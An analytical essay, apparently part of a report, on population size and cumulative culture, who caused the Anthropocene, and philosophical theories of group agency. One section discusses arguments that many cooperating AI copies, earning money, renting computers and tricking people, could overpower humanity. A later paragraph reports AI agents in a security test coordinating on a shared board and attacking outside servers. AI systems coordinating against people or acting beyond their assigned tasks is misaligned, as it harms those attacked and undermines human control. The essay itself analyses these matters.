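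*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) covers 40 groups of small-scale food producers. Population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool they had, and for 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of food running out did not explain the result. These are correlations, so they don't show whether more people led to better tools or better tools fed more people.

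### An experiment on losing a technique

An experimenter can avoid that problem by setting the size of each group. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and his colleagues, in which 366 male students played a computer game in teams of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net. Over 15 rounds, the players earned points by making tools and could learn from what their team-mates had made. Teams of 8 and 16 designed the best tools, and larger teams were also less likely to abandon the net.

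Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and argued that larger groups had done worse. A team of sixteen has sixteen chances for someone to persist with the net, so it should keep the net even if its members are no better at it. They calculated that the large teams had kept the net less often than their numbers alone would predict.

In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), Derex and his colleagues answered that this calculation started from the wrong figure for what one person would do alone. They estimated that an isolated player would have an 80 per cent chance of ending up making only arrowheads. To get the chance that a whole team does so, one multiplies together a 0.8 for each member, and the results come fairly close:

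| Team size | Chance that every member drops the net | Teams that had dropped it by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| 4 | 41% | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 8 | 17% | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| 16 | 3% | 1 of 12 (8%) |

Individual players in larger teams were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference could have been due to chance. On this analysis, a large team can preserve a difficult technique even when its average member is no more capable than a smaller team's, because only one person needs to still know how to do it.

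Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found that groups built up more skill than chains of single learners. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants folded paper planes after studying one, two or four earlier designs. Flight distance increased over the generations only among those who saw a single design. Four designs may have been too many to remember.

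### The case against population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) give the most thorough critique of the hypothesis in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person available. In small-scale societies, children mostly learn from their parents. Simulations in which learners copy a parent, or do whatever most people do, show no link between population size and skill. When learners copy people at random, a link appears only within a certain range of population sizes.

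They also doubt that a group which becomes less skilled would switch to simpler tools. Suppose a village catches 100 fish a day with nets, and a disease kills some of its best fishermen, so the catch falls to 90. In Henrich's model, the survivors switch to an easier technique, such as hand lines. But they have fewer people to feed, so they might keep using nets and eat as well as before. They could also practise more or trade with the next village.

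Tasmania also fits the model badly. Bone points are the only kind of artefact that archaeologists know Tasmanians stopped making, probably around 4,000 years ago. Making one takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes long after they gave up bone points, though all of these are harder to make.

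Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation. Two supported the population-size hypothesis, including Kline and Boyd's, and both concerned people who produced food. Neither accounted for specialization. A large society can support a full-time blacksmith, who gets better through practice, and her forge would add to the society's tools even if Henrich's mechanism played no part. In four of the other six studies, only measures of environmental risk predicted how complex the tools were.

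This criticism leaves the population-size hypothesis poorly supported for hunter-gatherers and undecided for farmers. Population size may also be the wrong measure. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* calculates that when many people learn from one teacher, a trait can behave as if it belonged to a much smaller population. But the case for cumulative culture doesn't depend on this dispute. Vaesen and his colleagues question what makes culture grow or shrink, and none of their objections implies that clever individuals invented it all on their own.

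### The species or the owners of steam engines?

People have very unequal shares of this culture. Nobody knows how to do more than a tiny fraction of what humanity can do, and many people have no access to the machines that give humanity most of its physical power. Historians have argued about what this inequality means for the idea of the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period when human activity shapes the planet's geology and climate. In 2024, geologists declined to make it an official epoch, but the word is still in wide use.

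Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian at the University of Chicago, set the terms of the dispute in *The Climate of History* (2009). Historians had long treated people as biological agents, who cut down trees and catch diseases. By burning fossil fuel, he argued, people have collectively become a geological agent, with effects on the scale of an ice age or an asteroid impact. Climate change therefore forces historians to think about the species. But nobody experiences being a species. A person can feel hungry or feel French, but can only infer from climate science that she belongs to a species that is changing the atmosphere.

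An agent in this sense doesn't need beliefs or goals. A chemist calls bleach an oxidizing agent without supposing that it wants anything. In later work, Chakrabarty compared humanity on this scale to a physical force, which moves things but has no experiences or intentions. In this view, humanity resembles the cyanobacteria that added oxygen to the atmosphere, except that some humans can learn about the effect they are having together.

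Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, human ecologists at Lund University, replied in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) that even this gives the species too much credit. Steam power was adopted by a small number of British manufacturers, not by humanity, because they had the capital to buy engines and expected to profit from them. In his work on Lancashire cotton mills, Malm argues that the owners switched to steam while water power was still plentiful and often cheaper. They did so because they could put an engine in a town, where there were plenty of workers and those who caused trouble were easier to replace.

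Malm and Hornborg mainly argue that something all humans share can't explain why only some of them did something. Some writers trace climate change back to the human control of fire, but all human societies have had fire for a very long time, and only a few built coal-fired factories. Malm and Hornborg add that steam power depended on inequality from the start, since the mills needed cheap cotton from slave plantations and cheap labour at home. They report that the rich countries, with under a fifth of the world's people in 2008, had produced nearly three-quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850.

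Emissions are still very unequal. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2023*, the highest-earning tenth of the world's people cause 48 per cent of emissions, and the poorer half cause 12 per cent. Someone in the top tenth therefore emits about twenty times as much, on average, as someone in the bottom half. Oxfam's *Climate Equality* (2023) attributes 16 per cent to the richest 1 per cent, as much as the poorest two-thirds of humanity produce. Fossil fuel use emits about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person each year in the United States, 2 in India, and less than a tenth of a tonne in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

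The pattern is now harder to attribute to a few Western owners. China produces nearly a third of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The top tenth of the world's population is some 800 million people, many of whom would call themselves middle-class and own no factory. The Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of factories, burned large amounts of coal and oil. Malm and Hornborg could answer that a state planning ministry is still a particular organization and not the species.

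Chakrabarty responded by imagining a fairer world with the same number of people and the same cheap fossil fuel. That world would be more just, but its climate would be worse because billions more people would own cars and fridges. So inequality explains who caused the warming, but sharing the same fuel more fairly would not have prevented it. This seems right, and it's compatible with what Malm and Hornborg say about history. The two sides are also closer on agency than they sound, since Malm and Hornborg attribute decisions to firms and states, while Chakrabarty attributes only an effect to humanity.

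Neither account covers the whole of human dominance. The moa hunters wiped out New Zealand's moa without steam engines, capital or a state. Farmers in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas had cleared forests long before anyone burned much coal. The ability to transform a landscape seems very widespread among humans, but a small minority first acquired the ability to warm the planet.

### Dominating while divided

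Humans fought one another throughout this history, but no other species gained control of anything as a result. During the twentieth century, wars and massacres killed well over a hundred million people. The Second World War alone killed about 3 per cent of the people then living. The human population still rose from about 1.6 billion to 6 billion over the century.

Some animals have benefited from conflicts between humans. The strip of land between North and South Korea, which few people have entered since 1953, has become a refuge for cranes. Fishing in the North Sea fell sharply during both world wars, when trawlers stayed in port or navies requisitioned them, and fish stocks recovered. But the fish could do nothing to prolong the wars, and the trawlers returned afterward.

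Division within the stronger side can also make things worse for the weaker side. After 1946 the whaling nations agreed on a total Antarctic catch for each season but did not divide it among themselves, so each fleet had a reason to kill as many whales as possible before the others used up the limit. The companies bought faster boats, and the season grew shorter. A single owner of all the whaling ships, however greedy, would have had some reason to leave enough whales to breed.

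Having many separate groups may have helped humans accumulate culture. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models populations that invent things separately and then mix through migration, so that people can combine ideas that neither group had put together. In a laboratory game where players built virtual totem poles, those in small, partly connected groups progressed faster than the same number of players in full contact, perhaps because people who can all see each other's work soon settle on the same approach.

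A group can dominate others without being united, and its lack of unity may even add to its power. Humans needed to cooperate within bands, firms and armies, and to trade with and copy other groups, but they did not need to agree about other animals. A logging company can destroy a gorilla's forest while its government is at war with a neighboring country.

### Could a divided group of AIs dominate humans?

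If divided humans could dominate every other large animal, perhaps divided AIs could dominate humans. This inference is part of a debate about whether AI systems could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people.

One argument that AIs could defeat humanity assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them. An estimate from the early 2020s suggests that training the first AI with human-level abilities would take enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and pay or trick people into helping them. On this view, it wouldn't matter if many companies and governments each had their own AIs, because the outcome would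 depend on the total strength of all the AIs compared with that of all the humans.

Like anthropologists' accounts of human dominance, the argument relies on numbers and shared work and doesn't require a lone genius. But it assumes from the start that the AIs cooperate, so it can't show that a divided group would win.

People discussing the argument have filled the gap with examples from history. One of them imagines a tiger that attacks a child and can't understand why the whole band comes after it. Raiders who sack one farming village may be just as surprised when an army arrives from the others. European powers fought each other for centuries but divided up most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. In each case the winners couldn't make peace with one another in general, but they cooperated well enough against outsiders. The writer expects rival AIs to do the same and to leave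 humans out of their deals.

Others doubt that AIs would cooperate even to that extent. AIs from similar training might share many goals, but if each pursues its goals to the extreme, a small difference could set them against each other. Some people expect AIs to trust one another deeply because they could read each other's source code. An AI would still have to check that the other is running the code it shows, and the other might have good reasons to cheat. A conflict between AIs could give humans time to act, but it could also harm them, as competition between fishing countries harmed the North Sea cod.

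The comparison with animals shows that AIs would not need to form a single agent to dominate humans. Humans were divided too when they came to dominate whales, so having many AIs with different owners would not by itself keep humans safe. But the comparison is a much weaker reason to think that divided AIs probably would dominate humans, because humans differ from whales in relevant ways.

Animals can't use human knowledge, but humans could use much of what AIs discover, and AIs learn from what humans have written. Grace expects AIs that are moderately more capable than people to add to this shared knowledge, much as a household today sells its labour rather than developing its own private technology. AIs might also lack wages, property and legal rights, all of which help people gain power. But these barriers last only as long as people maintain them, and Grace's best guess is that AIs would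 be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating.

Humans can also bargain with one faction against another. There are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, considerably more than in the 1980s, because some people protect them from others. The gorillas did nothing to recruit their protectors and couldn't replace them if the protectors lost interest. People, by contrast, could offer an AI electricity, computer chips or legal protection in return for help against a rival AI, or set several AIs to watch each other.

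Weaker human groups have tried to exploit rivalries between stronger ones, with mixed results. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept much of their land and influence by avoiding a firm commitment to either Britain or France, each of which feared that they would join the other. They lost most of this leverage in 1763, when France gave up its territory on the North American mainland. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, though it had to give up territory to both empires. No African government had a seat at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European states agreed on rules for claiming African land.

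Bargaining worked as long as the stronger powers remained rivals and needed something the weaker party could provide or withhold. An AI that depends on power stations run by people has a reason to keep its side of a deal, but it loses that reason once it has its own power stations.

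## Groups that form judgments of their own

Companies and governments can make deals and keep them even though the people in them disagree about many things. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe how such groups work, mainly in their book *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, a group is an agent if its members have organized it to form views about the world and goals for changing it, to revise both when circumstances change, and to act on them. The views and goals must also stay reasonably consistent with one another.

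In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List defines beliefs and desires by their function. A belief is any state that represents a system's surroundings and guides its actions, and a desire is any state that sets a target. In a person, these states are presumably patterns of brain activity. In a company, a belief might be a sales forecast that the board has approved and that managers consult before ordering stock. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and cats and dogs qualify.

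Staying consistent is harder for a group than for a person, because a group can contradict itself even when none of its members does.

### Three judges and a broken contract

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, he owes damages only if he had a valid contract with her (p) and broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | He broke it (q) | He owes damages (p and q) |
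|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown | yes | no | no |
| Clark | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Brown thinks the contract was valid and the builder kept to it. Clark thinks the builder did what the contract forbade, but that the contract was void. Both reason logically and conclude that he owes nothing. Yet if the court settles each question by majority, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the builder broke it, and that he owes nothing, though no judge believes all three.

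The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. It also arises when either of two conditions is enough. In one of their cases, a convicted man gets a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the complaint about evidence, another accepts only the complaint about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three want a retrial, but a majority rejects each of the grounds for it.

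In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) generalizes the paradox and calls it the "discursive dilemma". He argues that any group that avows purposes will face it and has to deal with it by reasoning as a group.

The three members of a small housing co-operative vote in March to replace the roof and in June not to raise rents. In September they must decide whether to close the laundry, which is now the only way to pay the roofer. Ana voted for the roof and against higher rents, so she votes to close it. Ben also wanted the roof, but he would have raised rents to pay for it. Carla opposed both the roof and higher rents. Ben and Carla therefore vote to keep the laundry open, and the co-operative has promised money it doesn't have. A set of opinion-poll results could stay inconsistent like this indefinitely, but the co-operative has to pay the roofer.

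### What the 2002 theorem rules out

A cleverer way of counting votes would not avoid the problem, because List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can meet all of a particular set of conditions. In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), the economist Robert Sugden describes their paper as one of the main points of reference for what is now a large literature.

- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent.
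- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap views.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. If two votes are enough to accept p, then two votes are enough to accept q or "not q".
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its other views.

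The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge two independent propositions and a compound of them, such as "p and q". For three members, the judges' table is enough to prove it. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes for a proposition matters, so the proof depends on whether two votes are enough for the group to accept it.

1. Suppose two votes are enough. In the table, p has two votes, q has two, and "not both p and q" has two. The group accepts all of them, which is a contradiction.
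2. Suppose two votes are not enough. Then the group doesn't accept p. Since its views must be complete, it accepts "not p", which has only Clark's vote, so one vote must be enough. But "p and q" also has one vote, from Adams. The group therefore accepts "p and q" along with "not p", which is again a contradiction.

The proof is even shorter for a group of two members. If they disagree about p, then p and "not p" get one vote each, and the group has to accept both or neither.

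The theorem resembles Kenneth Arrow's earlier result about combining preferences, but it concerns a group's beliefs. It doesn't imply that groups usually contradict themselves. The three judges, for example, would have been consistent as a group if Clark had thought the contract valid.

### Ways out of the dilemma

To guarantee consistent views, a group must give up at least one of the conditions. It could give up anonymity and let one member decide everything, but then the group would have no views except hers.

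The group could also leave some questions undecided. Suppose it accepts a proposition only when more than two-thirds of its members do. If more than two-thirds accept p and more than two-thirds accept q, then more than one-third must accept both, which leaves fewer than two-thirds to reject "p and q". The group therefore never contradicts itself on these questions. But two judges out of three are not more than two-thirds, so the court in the example would have no view on any of its questions and could not give the builder a verdict. Longer arguments need a higher threshold, such as more than three-quarters for a conclusion that depends on three premises.

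Universal domain is less important if the members' disagreements follow a pattern. Majority voting works if the members can sit in a row so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end and all the no votes at the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three judges can't be seated this way, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to sit at an end, and a row has only two ends. Discussion sometimes brings people's views into this kind of order, though a group can't rely on it.

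List and Pettit think the most promising solution is to give up systematicity by letting the group's view on one question depend on its views on others. The simplest way is premise-based voting, in which the judges vote on p and on q, and the court works out the verdict from the results. The court then finds that the builder must pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't.

Sequential priority is a more general version. The group takes questions in some order and votes on each one, unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer. With the same three judges, the order determines the result:

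| Order of questions | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, "p and q" | yes | yes | yes (follows) |
| "p and q", p, q | yes | no (follows) | no |
| "p and q", q, p | no (follows) | yes | no |

Each of these results is consistent, but each overrules a majority on one question. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore decide whether the builder pays. A group can also settle a question by accident, as when a company makes a minor decision and discovers months later that it has ruled out something important.

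Pettit describes a more flexible method, in which members vote provisionally and then look at the results together. If a new vote conflicts with something the group has already accepted, they discuss which view to give up. The housing co-operative could cancel the roof, raise the rents or close the laundry. No formula determines the choice, and the same votes might lead to a different one in another year. The method takes time, and someone has to keep track of everything the group has decided, but it lets the group correct old mistakes, which is a large part of what we expect from anyone who reasons.

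### Group agents and pretenders

People often use a singular noun for a group that has no such procedure. Newspapers report that the art world is in mourning or that the international community has lost patience. Even people who act together may not form an agent. When four strangers push a car out of a snowdrift, they share an aim, but once the car is free the group may have nothing left to think or do.

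Pettit has proposed several conditions for telling a group agent from this sort of pretender. A group agent must change how it pursues its goals when circumstances change. Its members must knowingly go along with this, though not always willingly. A conscript who hates the war still contributes to what his army does. Members also need to follow a voice that speaks for the group, either an authorized spokesperson, such as a president, or a voice they construct from votes and documents. A group with such a voice can make commitments and honour them.

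The bathers who link arms to search for a lost child would meet some of these conditions. They would move to the rocks if somebody saw a red hat there, and they would probably follow whoever had started giving directions. But none of them could promise the lifeguards that the group would come back next Saturday. The international community does worse, because it has many spokespeople and none can make commitments for the others.

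### Does the group itself believe anything?

We can say that teenagers like a certain app without supposing that teenagers as a group like anything. List calls this an aggregate attitude, a summary of what individuals think based on a rule such as a majority or an average. An observer can calculate one for people who share only a year of birth, and a different rule may give a different answer. A corporate attitude is one that a group holds as an agent and acts on. For example, a state may act on its intelligence service's beliefs about a foreign harbour that most of its citizens have never heard of.

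List also describes common attitudes, which everyone in a group holds while knowing that everyone else does. Banknotes keep their value partly because of a common belief that other people will accept them. Such beliefs help people coordinate, but the people who use a currency are not a single agent.

The discursive dilemma is the main argument that corporate attitudes are real and not just aggregate attitudes under another name:

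1. A group that pursues goals over time needs consistent views on connected questions.
2. Unless it is willing to drop some other reasonable condition, it can't guarantee consistency by settling each question from its members' views on that question alone.
3. The group's view on a question must therefore depend partly on what members think about other questions, or on what the group has already decided.
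4. So we can know what every member thinks about a question without knowing what the group thinks about it.
5. If we need the group's view to explain what the group does, we have good reason to count that view as real.

A group can reach a judgment that all its members reject. Pettit imagines employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Suppose each of three employees doubts a different one of these claims. Each claim then has a majority of two to one, so premise-based voting commits the group to giving up the pay rise, even though every employee thinks it shouldn't.

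The employees' thoughts and actions, together with their rules, still determine what the group thinks, so this doesn't imply an extra mind separate from them. List compares this to the view that a person's beliefs depend entirely on her brain, even though we couldn't match each belief to one neuron.

Philosophers disagreed about group agents long before anyone proved a theorem about them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) outlines some of the main positions. Shortly after the Second World War, Lewis argued that only individuals act and answer for what they do, so talk of collective agency is shorthand at best. French later replied that a corporation's organization chart and decision rules combine individuals' intentions and acts into a decision of the corporation. Velasquez objected that only a conscious mind can literally have intentions, and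 that a corporation has them only in an "as-if" sense, because we find the comparison with a person useful or because the law requires us to treat it that way.

The theorem can't settle the dispute with Velasquez. If beliefs require consciousness, a company has none, however well it reasons, and neither would an unconscious robot. But this report's definition of an agent doesn't include consciousness, and anyone negotiating with a company needs to know what will guide its actions, whether or not it feels anything.

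### When members vote strategically

The philosopher Lars Moen, in *Eliminating Group Agency*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. He argues that treating a group as an agent hides the strategies its members use to control it, and that we would explain social life better in terms of individuals, without group agents.

If the three judges vote honestly, premise-based voting makes the builder pay. But Brown, who thinks the contract was valid, doesn't want him to pay, so she could vote that it was invalid. With Clark's vote, that would make a majority, and the builder would owe nothing. The court's record would be consistent, but it would include the judgment that the contract was invalid, even though two of the three judges believe it was valid.

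An observer who treats the court as an agent would expect it to find the next contract of this kind invalid too. But if Brown has no reason to lie in the next case, she will vote honestly and the court will reverse itself. What Brown wanted explains the reversal, which would otherwise look like an odd change of mind.

List and Pettit had already discussed strategic voting in *Group Agency*, where they treat it mainly as a problem of design. A voting method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting her views. List and Franz Dietrich showed that whether a method is strategy-proof depends on what members care about. Premise-based voting gives judges no incentive to lie if they want the court to get each premise right, but it gives them one if they care only about the verdict. In that case, voting directly on the verdict removes the incentive, but the court then has no agreed reasons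 for its decision.

They can also reply that strategic members don't stop a group from acting on its own views. The builder keeps his money because of the court's judgment, whatever Brown's motives were. A supplier who wants to know whether a company will pay an invoice usually learns more from the contract than from the rivalries among the directors.

Moen is right that these rivalries sometimes explain what the group-level account can't, especially in a small body whose members care a lot about the result. But this seems a reason to use both kinds of explanation. We don't stop calling a woman an agent because a brain scan explains her slurred speech better than her beliefs do. The case for denying that a group is an agent is strongest when its official views change so often with its members' manoeuvres that those views no longer help predict what it will do.

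Other critics accept that, as the dilemma shows, a group's intentions can't always be both rational and the direct result of a fixed voting rule. List and Pettit give up the simple rule to preserve rationality. These critics argue that one could instead keep the rule and conclude that group agency is often not rational. People do say that a parliament decided something when it voted for it, even if it voted for the opposite the week before.

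List argues that an agent has to be at least somewhat rational. We know independently that people are agents, so we make allowances when someone behaves strangely. With a group, whoever claims that it is an agent has to show that it is. If we can't make sense of its behaviour as an attempt to achieve something, we should conclude that there is no agent, as we do with a stampede. But the requirement is mild. People are agents even though they have inconsistent preferences and make mistakes about probability, and a parliament can likewise pass two conflicting laws and still be an agent. It would fail the requirement only if its contradictions were so common that nobody could tell what it was trying to do.

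That answer seems reasonable, although it makes group agency a matter of degree. We can't settle the question from ordinary speech either, since people also say that the markets panicked.

### From a boardroom to the human species

A well-run corporation easily meets the criterion. Its board adopts a plan, its accountants report whether the plan is working, and its managers can change course without asking what each employee thinks. Its departments may contradict each other, but someone is responsible for noticing when they do. If the company promises the same warehouse to two customers, it has to resolve the conflict.

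A court can qualify too, though sometimes only because its members make it consistent. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a murder conviction could stand after a trial that used a confession made to a prison informant. Five of the nine justices thought the informant had coerced the confession, and five thought using it had not been harmless. Together these answers meant a new trial, but only four justices accepted both. Anthony Kennedy didn't think the confession was coerced, so on his own view the conviction would have stood. But he accepted the majority's answer on that point, in effect reasoning from the court's premise instead of his own, and provided the fifth vote for a new trial.

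Markets show that consistency isn't enough. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, which List describes, people trade bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins. If we ignore attitudes to risk, someone who thinks the candidate has a 60 per cent chance will pay up to 60 cents, so we can read the price as the market's estimate of the probability. The estimates also tend to be consistent. If a bet that the candidate will win costs 60 cents and a bet that he will lose costs 30, anyone can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of a dollar. Traders who notice this will push the prices up until they add up to a dollar.

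The market therefore has something like beliefs, and they may well be more consistent than those of many committees. But it has no goal, and it does nothing with its estimate. The consistency of the prices is a by-product of traders trying to make money. List classes "what the markets expect" as an aggregate attitude. If a company or a campaign acts on the price, that company or campaign is the agent.

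The United Nations General Assembly is a harder case. It has 193 member states with one vote each, a permanent staff and a long record of resolutions that delegates quote. It approves the UN's budget and decides how much each state should pay, so it can act on its decisions about the organization itself. On most other matters it can only make recommendations. If it calls for a ceasefire, it has no troops to enforce one, and governments that voted in favour may keep selling weapons. It looks like a weak group agent with a narrow range of action. Its members are states, so even a much stronger Assembly would not show that all the people living in them formed one agent.

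Humanity as a whole fails the criterion because it has plenty of aggregate attitudes but no procedure for turning them into a decision. Disagreement among its members doesn't disqualify it, since company boards disagree too. A pollster could ask every adult whether the world should burn less fuel, whether energy should stay cheap and whether governments should pay for the difference. The majority answers might well contradict each other, as the housing co-operative's did. The co-operative has to resolve the contradiction before it can pay its roofer, but without a decision procedure, nobody has to resolve humanity's. The moa hunters had no such procedure either.

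People could still organize themselves into an agent, although it is puzzling how any group does this. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that in Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. It is hard to see how they could take that step as a group unless they were already an agent. Perhaps they don't need to take it as a group. A few founders can each agree to follow a procedure, and others can join later, as often happens with clubs. A world body could perhaps begin the same way, but it would be an agent on behalf of humanity only if most people, or their governments, went along with its decisions even when they had voted for something else.

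A recent borderline case involves AI systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately during a security test found a shared message board, and around 700 of them later took part in an attack on outside servers. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes how they developed conventions for claiming tasks and calling a halt, and how projects continued after individual coordinators left. Some agents treated the collective's goals as reasons to act, even when this hurt their own assigned tasks. Grinbaum notes that philosophical accounts of group agency usually require much more than coordination, and he places the collective between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing, and it had no unified procedure for forming decisions. On List and Pettit's account, the missing procedure matters more, because a company can replace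 its whole staff and remain the same agent, but the message board gave the collective no settled way to notice its own contradictions.

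## Groups bound by shared intentions or commitments

People can act together without any procedure for forming group judgments. Two neighbours can carry a sofa upstairs without voting on anything. They seem to differ from two strangers who happen to climb the same stairs in what each intends or has agreed to do with the other. Philosophers and economists disagree about what this bond is and whether it makes the pair an agent.

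### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, builds shared action out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. His usual example, which he develops most fully in *Shared Agency* (2014), is two people painting a house together. Slightly simplified, they share an intention to paint it if:

1. Each intends that the two of them paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do it through both people's intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together.
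3. Each believes that they will succeed if both keep to their intentions, and that each will do so only if the other does.
4. All of this is common knowledge, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

As they work, they also adjust to each other. One scrapes faster when she sees that the other has opened the paint.

Two people can share an intention to paint a house without their plans matching in every detail. One may want to sell the house and the other may just like the colour. But if one insists on painting it all red and the other all blue, they don't yet share an intention.

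The second condition also excludes some cases of coercion. Bratman imagines two gangsters who each intend that they go to New York together, but each plans to achieve this by locking the other in the boot of his car. Neither intends that they get there through the other's intention, so the case fails the condition.

People who meet Bratman's conditions act together, but this doesn't make them a group agent. Each intention belongs to one painter or the other, and the pair need not have any beliefs of its own. The conditions also suit small groups best. Humanity could meet them only if billions of people had the same aim and knew this about one another. Scott Shapiro has extended the approach to very large groups, whose members follow a plan that a few people designed for them, but humanity has no such plan either.

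### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks that intentions alone leave something out. Suppose Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack strides ahead without a word. Sue has the standing to call him back and ask what he thinks he is doing. She would not have that standing with a stranger who happened to be walking beside her. If Jack merely had an intention, he could drop it whenever he liked, as he could other intentions.

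Gilbert argues, in an account she has developed since *On Social Facts* (1989), that Jack and Sue have made a joint commitment. Each openly expresses readiness to commit with the other to walking as a body, and both know this. "As a body" means that they are to behave, as far as possible, like a single walker. They then share one commitment, which neither can cancel without the other. Each owes it to the other to keep up, which is why Sue can complain.

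Bratman can answer that the complaint arises because people who act together have usually made promises or encouraged each other to rely on them. That seems right for many cases, though two people who started walking together after only a nod would probably feel entitled to complain too.

Gilbert calls people with a joint commitment a "plural subject". They can commit jointly to a belief as well as an aim, so a committee can believe something that none of its members privately thinks. A plural subject that has beliefs and aims and acts on them is a group agent. Jack and Sue are a marginal case, since they share only one aim and have nothing more to do together once they get home.

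In later work, Gilbert argues that joint commitment can bind a whole country, even if most citizens never meet, as long as they openly show their readiness to commit and generally know that others have done so. It can also bind people who agreed under pressure. But extending it to everyone alive looks hopeless. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, the philosopher Bill Wringe finds it implausible that the world's population is jointly ready in this way, although he wants to defend humanity's obligations. If a trawler crew empties a fishing ground, people can accuse it of breaking the law or a treaty, but not of breaking a commitment it made with all other humans.

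### Team reasoning in the Hi-Lo game

The economist Michael Bacharach, followed by Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, looked for the bond in the way people reason. Imagine that two friends lose each other in a strange town and their phones are dead. They could meet in a warm café or in a leaking bus shelter, and each has to choose without hearing from the other. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the two of them:

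| | He goes to the café | He goes to the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the café | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| She goes to the shelter | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Almost everyone would go to the café, but this is hard to explain on the usual assumption that each player chooses her best reply to what she expects the other to do. If she thinks he will go to the café with probability p, going there is worth 10p to her and going to the shelter is worth 1 − p, so she should choose the café if p is more than 1/11.

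That is a low requirement, but she still needs some reason to think he will meet it. His choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on without end. If each were sure the other would go to the shelter, both would go, and neither could do better by switching alone.

In team reasoning, the friends stop asking "What should I do?" and ask "What should we do?" In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Gold and Sugden edited after his death, Bacharach argues that people often think like this once they see themselves as a group. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

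1. We are the members of this group, and each of us identifies with it.
2. Each of us wants the best result for the group.
3. The best combination is for both of us to go to the café.
4. So each of us should do her or his part in that combination.

She no longer has to predict his choice by working out what he expects her to choose. But she does need to think that he identifies with the group, and this matters more when helping the group is risky.

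Suppose two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while someone who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with −5. Anyone who thinks only of herself will defect, since she gets 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than −5 if the other defects. Someone who reasons for the team looks at the average result, which is 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and −0.5 if they differ.

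Let w be the chance that any given player reasons for the team. If team reasoners cooperate and the others defect, the expected average is:

3w² + 2w(1 − w)(−0.5) + (1 − w)² = 5w² − 3w + 1

If everyone defects, the payoff is 1, so cooperating is better for the team only if w is more than 3/5. Below that, even someone who cares only about the team should defect.

Gold and Sugden call intentions formed this way collective intentions, and treat the team as a unit of agency. But each friend also has the team's aim, and all the reasoning takes place in their own heads. By the stricter definition of a group agent, this is shared action rather than group agency, though an organization could develop from it. Some people ask what humanity should do about fishing or carbon, and try to do their part. Since few of them could honestly put w for the rest of the world at 60 per cent, they may sensibly hold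 back where acting alone would require a large sacrifice and achieve little.

### Rovane's commitment to rational unity

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that a group agent exists when there is a commitment to overall rational unity at the level of the group. This requires much more than a shared aim, because the group's beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears are meant to form one consistent set in which each bears on the others.

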